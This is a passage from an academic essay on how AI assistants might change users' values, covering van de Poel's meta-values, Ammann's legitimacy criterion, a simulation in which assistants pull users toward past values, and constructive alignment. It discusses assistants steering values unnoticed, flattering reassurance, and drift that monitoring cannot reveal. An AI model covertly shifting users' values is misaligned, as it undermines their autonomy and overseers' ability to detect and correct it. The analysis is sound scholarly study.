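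None of these studies establishes a change in values in van de Poel and Kudina's sense of shared standards. An opinion about social media combines standards with beliefs about facts. Someone who reads that social media helps lonely people may come to view it more favourably without caring any more or less about loneliness. Values may also change less easily than opinions. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites research in which implicit biases proved hard to change for long, while weaker attitudes responded more readily to new evidence. But implicit biases aren't the same as values, so this is only a rough guide.

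A convincing study of value change would need to last much longer. Researchers could randomly assign people to assistants that interpret privacy differently, then wait some months and ask about cases that never came up in the conversations. They could ask again after people stopped using the assistants. If the groups still differed, and explained their answers with different ideas of privacy, that would be good evidence that the assistants had changed what privacy meant to the participants. For the change to count as value adaptation, the new meaning would also have to become shared.

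The existing evidence makes the argument's third premise plausible, since a system that can shift opinions might, with enough use, shift the standards behind them. The evidence doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the effect is.

### Influence without unease

Kudina and van de Poel's account of value change starts from unease, so it does not fit well when an AI moves the target by changing the values it is meant to be aligned with. A tactful assistant could influence someone without anything feeling wrong. It might even remove unease that would have led to an inquiry, for example by reassuring a user after a quarrel that she had behaved well. The higher ratings Sharma and colleagues found are at least consistent with this.

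Kudina's broader view works better because it allows values to be revised without a crisis. But then inquiry no longer explains the change, and something else has to explain why the change lasts.

Asking users to report misalignment has a similar problem. A diary like the one Arzberger and colleagues used records what people notice, so users whose standards had drifted towards the model's would report less and less. Boenink and Kudina's approach would partly address this, because it looks for values in what people do as well as in what they say. Researchers could compare how regular users and other people handle the same moral problem without an assistant. Ideally, they would start before most people become regular users, because a suitable comparison group will be harder to find afterwards.

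## Can an AI system follow changing values without steering them?

In the last chapter of her book, Kudina compares three responses to the ethical Collingridge dilemma, the problem of judging a technology too early or too late. Swierstra and colleagues try to imagine changes in people's values long in advance, van de Poel would watch for them as the technology spreads, and Kudina would study people just before its wide release.

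### Scenarios, experiments and studies "just in time"

Swierstra and colleagues write technomoral scenarios about what they call soft impacts, such as new expectations and responsibilities. Policymakers tend to neglect these impacts because they are harder to measure than health risks or costs. To keep a scenario plausible, Swierstra and colleagues first describe current morality around the technology. They then work out what the technology could unsettle and imagine how people might settle it again. Kudina objects that the scenarios are often set in a distant future, and that they describe possible outcomes without explaining how people's values come to change.

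Van de Poel considers such predictions too unreliable to guide decisions, and worries that scenarios distract the public from real problems. He lists sixteen conditions for running his social experiments responsibly. For example, the experimenters should monitor the effects, expand gradually and be willing to stop. The people affected should know about the experiment, have a say in how it runs and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Kudina thinks that without a well-grounded way to look ahead, such experiments would be little more than trial and error.

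With AI assistants, some of these conditions may also protect people less than they seem to. A right to withdraw helps only people who want to withdraw, and an assistant that has changed someone's values may have removed that desire. A company can't warn users about changes nobody has foreseen.

Kudina calls her own kind of study "just in time", because researchers can do it when a product is still a prototype or only a few people have it. She expects researchers to miss some changes and to predict others that never happen.

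She also admits she has not shown how this escape from the dilemma would work in practice, and suggests a practical study as a next step. For AI, I expect such studies to be better at finding what a value specification leaves out than at detecting slow drift, since a few weeks of interviews before release can't show the effects of a year of use. Companies also keep changing their models after release, so researchers would have to repeat the studies.

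### Meta-values

Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, adds a second layer of values for AI systems because they can adapt their own behaviour to their surroundings. Their properties therefore depend on how they have evolved as well as on how engineers designed them. Building in fairness at the start lets designers deal with the problems they foresee, but not with problems that nobody could have known about or that depend on future events.

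Meta-values govern how a system may change. Van de Poel's candidates are transparency, accountability, reversibility and adaptability. In practice, people would monitor the system for as long as it was in use and keep the power to intervene. The system would store earlier versions so that people could restore one. They would also need to understand how the system had changed, so that they could choose the right version and prevent the same unwanted change from happening again.

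Some researchers would instead give machines moral abilities, so that they could keep their own development within acceptable limits. Van de Poel objected that the technology was very far from artificial moral intelligence, partly because people don't fully understand what their own moral abilities consist of. He also argued that even a machine with those abilities would not remove the ignorance and uncertainty that lead to unintended consequences. It might add to them, because attempts to control a complex system often make it more complex and more vulnerable to unexpected events.

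His remarks about what AI could do are now dated. He thought people had more reason to worry about AI systems that weren't intelligent enough for their tasks than about ones that were too intelligent. Models have since become much more capable, and OpenAI's Model Spec now relies on them to understand people's intentions and values in cases that instructions don't cover. His point about complexity still holds, because it doesn't depend on AI being limited. Value change gives another reason for caution, since a system whose values had drifted would judge itself by those drifted values.

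Human overseers have the same problem if the system has influenced them. Van de Poel requires only that people be able to reverse the system's evolution, because he thinks it unrealistic to require that all its consequences be reversible. Those consequences include changes in users' values. In the earlier numerical example, users' values moved towards those of a system that never changed, so monitoring the system would have revealed nothing and there would have been no better version to restore.

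Meta-values may themselves be open to reinterpretation, although Van de Poel wants engineers to build them in as immutable constraints. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm because their meaning depends more on context and is more likely to change than that of reversibility. A stable meaning is plausible for reversibility in the narrow sense of keeping old versions, but less so for transparency, since he elsewhere calls explainability a somewhat new value that arose in response to machine learning. People may also come to think that a system is not reversible if its effects on users are permanent.

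Engineers can make it hard for a system to delete its stored versions, but they can't permanently define what counts as an adequate explanation or an undesirable change. It would make more sense to prevent the system from changing meta-values while letting people revise them through a slow, public procedure. Meta-values would then help people change course, though people would still need their ordinary values to decide when.

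### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that human values have to be malleable because people regularly meet situations they had never considered, and they can't have been born with a view about all of them. She counts refining an existing value as a real change if the refinement could have gone another way. Her example is Clara, who thinks honesty means not saying false things and later decides that it also rules out other kinds of deception. This kind of change is close to what Kudina studies.

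Ammann concludes that developers face a value change problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) states that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. An assistant that kept its users' values fixed would therefore fail this standard, even if it never manipulated anyone.

Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it happens, not by whether the new value is good. She compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches what a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it and could have stopped or changed course, while the cult took much of that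 ability away from Elsa. She finds Finley's case unclear and presents her criterion as a starting point.

The criterion is useful because a developer can apply it without first deciding whether people ought to love jazz. But it seems too weak, because an assistant can meet it while influencing people without their noticing. A user who doesn't notice the influence has no reason to stop, even though she could at any time, so the ability to change course is of little use unless people can also tell that they are being steered.

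In other cases the criterion seems too strict. Becoming a parent often changes what people care about, and they can't easily stop it once the child has arrived, but few would call the change illegitimate. Children don't direct much of their own moral education either. The criterion also fits individuals better than shared values. When European courts helped establish the right to be forgotten, most people had no control over the process, though they could have objected through politics. A fuller account would need to say when a public process is legitimate, as well as a private one.

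### What happens if assistants hold people to their past values?

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how AI might slow legitimate change. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, gave every simulated person an assistant that estimates its user's values and updates the estimate as they change. *V* stands for the person's values, *M* for the assistant's estimate, and *E* for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. At each step:

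*M*(t+1) = *M*(t) + λ[*V*(t) − *M*(t)]

*V*(t+1) = *V*(t) + α[*M*(t) − *V*(t)] + *w*[*E*(t) − *V*(t)] + social influence + random exploration

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns about the person, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. Social influence draws people towards the average values of their neighbours. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge the usage may not be standard. It measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate. Because the estimate is always a little out of date, the assistant pulls the person towards their own past values.

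The standard simulation had 1,000 people with assistants and ran for 10,000 steps. Values had 60 dimensions, 40 concerning the whole society and 20 concerning particular communities. Tomašev and colleagues varied α, λ, *w*, the amount of social influence and how *E* changed, by slow drift or sudden shock. People did better when their values, and the estimates their assistants acted on, were close to *E*. They used an assistant more when its estimate was close to their own values.

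In a simplified version that can be solved exactly, conditions drift at a constant speed *v* and the person ends up behind them by *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*). Any fixed α above zero increases this lag. With the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step), the lag is 0.08. It would be 0.04 if the assistant had no influence (α = 0) and 0.24 if α were 0.5.

But the gap between the person and the assistant settles at *v*/λ, which is 0.02 in all three cases. A developer who measured only this gap could not tell a harmless assistant from one that was holding its user far behind. I think this is the most useful result for alignment, because it shows that the problem in the earlier numerical example can also arise when an assistant keeps learning.

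After a shock, people took longer to recover when α was higher, and recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with a very large shock, people with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but also prove that the basic model always recovers from a shock eventually. The run ended 120 steps after the shock. By their equations and default settings, closing two-thirds of the gap takes about 45 steps when α is 0.1 and 130 when it is 0.5.

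They then tried adaptive alignment, in which α falls when the person's values are far from *E* and rises again as they get closer. This let people move away from their old values much sooner than a fixed α of 0.8 did. But if the assistant still learned slowly, its estimate stayed near the old values and pulled people back toward them once α rose again. Combining adaptive alignment with faster learning largely solved this.

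An extension of the model adds a fixed value specification in the form of a developer's written constitution, which also pulls on each assistant's estimate and, through it, on the users. Suppose two groups live in circumstances that favour opposite values, +1 and −1, and the constitution sits at 0. If its pull on the assistants is as strong as their rate of learning, and the other settings stay at their defaults, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even though they never influence each other. Much of their difference disappears, as in the crowding out described earlier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that constitutions whose principles vary with context may help.

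People slow down in the simulation because its equations assume a pull towards the past. Nobody has measured α in real users. The model also gives everyone an assistant with the same properties and leaves out births and deaths, although values often change as one generation replaces another.

The more serious difficulty is *E*, which the researchers set themselves. A real assistant using the adaptive rule would have to know which values suit the times before it could tell that its user had fallen behind, and Tomašev and colleagues say it would have to rely on indirect signals. They also admit that *E* could move in a harmful direction, for example towards weaker human rights, in which case an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them. The adaptive rule therefore reduces the assistant's influence only by relying on somebody's judgement about how values ought to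 change.

### Who would choose the path?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and propose to govern how they do it. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Their framework comes from control theory, the mathematics of guiding systems that change over time. A person's preferences are part of what the AI system's actions alter. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole path, subject to five constraints:

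- It should not set the layers against each other, for instance by feeding an urge that undermines a long-term commitment.
- The person, looking back at the end, should not reject the path taken.
- The system may move preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline.
- It should not worsen factual mistakes on which preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep her options open.

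In the test of looking back, the person judges the path by the preferences she has at the end of it, so a system that had worn down her concern for privacy could easily win her approval. Protection against this must therefore come mainly from the limit on influence, which depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. The advantage of using a baseline, rather than holding people to their old values, is that changes that would have happened anyway don't count against the limit. But nobody can observe what would have happened anyway, so developers would have to estimate it.

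Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baselines or the limits, and say that choosing them reflects normative commitments. They want people to state these commitments openly, but don't settle who should make them. They expect designers and institutions to design the interactions, which in practice would often mean the company selling the system. They also think intervention may be necessary where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. That seems right in some cases, but it gives whoever sets the limits considerable power over other people's values.

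Van de Poel's conditions for social experiments offer part of an answer, because they require democratic approval and a say for the people affected. The public could approve outer limits, and individuals could choose limits for their own assistants within them. But a majority could approve a path that a minority had good reason to resist, and some voters would already be using the system.

### Do only instrumental values change?

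A critic could say that the problem is much smaller than it looks, because people change only their instrumental values, which they hold as a means to something else. Their terminal values, which they hold for their own sake, would stay the same. Ammann illustrates the objection with someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates. When she learns that the box is empty, she stops wanting it but likes chocolate as much as before. Similarly, Garry may come to love poetry only because he has discovered that it gives him pleasure.

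This explains many apparent value changes rather well. For example, people who lose faith in consent forms may simply have learned that the forms protect privacy badly. If all value change were like this, a developer could align a system to fixed terminal values and let it work out the other values as the facts changed.

The critic could also concede that every ordinary value changes and propose a fixed rule for handling the changes. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a man who is deciding whether to adopt a child and knows that becoming a parent may change his values. Pettigrew argues that he should decide as though he were a group of his present and future selves, each with its own values. An AI system could apply that rule indefinitely. However, a system that influences its users would also influence which future selves the rule counts. The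 rule would need to exclude selves that came about illegitimately, which brings back the difficulties with Ammann's criterion.

Dewey would reject the division between terminal and instrumental values. Kanwal and Tran cite his view that goals emerge during action as provisional "ends-in-view", which people adjust in response to what happens. Dewey also held that people can't sensibly judge an end apart from what it takes to reach it and what it leads to. He thought that an end, once reached, becomes a means to something further. Reading poetry might change what Garry counts as pleasure, so that he comes to value poems that disturb him. He could still say he reads for pleasure, but he would mean something different by it.

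This is a good objection to writing terminal values into a specification. People may well reinterpret a value that is specific enough to guide a system, such as "control over one's information". A vaguer value, such as "what is good for people", would survive any reinterpretation but leave the system to decide almost everything for itself.

Some terminal values may still be fixed. Most people's aversion to severe pain seems neither provisional nor a means to anything else, and Ammann accepts that evolution may have made some values much less likely to change than others. People who revise their goals may also be discovering what they wanted all along. Dewey could reply that such a hidden goal explains little if nobody can identify it in advance. A goal that nobody can identify in advance could still exist, but it would be a poor target for alignment.

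Dewey's answer is weaker against fixed rules for how values change, because his own method of testing values by acting on them resembles such a rule. People could revise that method too, but they would need some method for doing so. A developer could therefore reasonably keep a few of these rules, such as a ban on hidden influence, constant while a system is in use. People would still have to decide what counts as hidden, and it would be a mistake to ask only those who had used the system for years.
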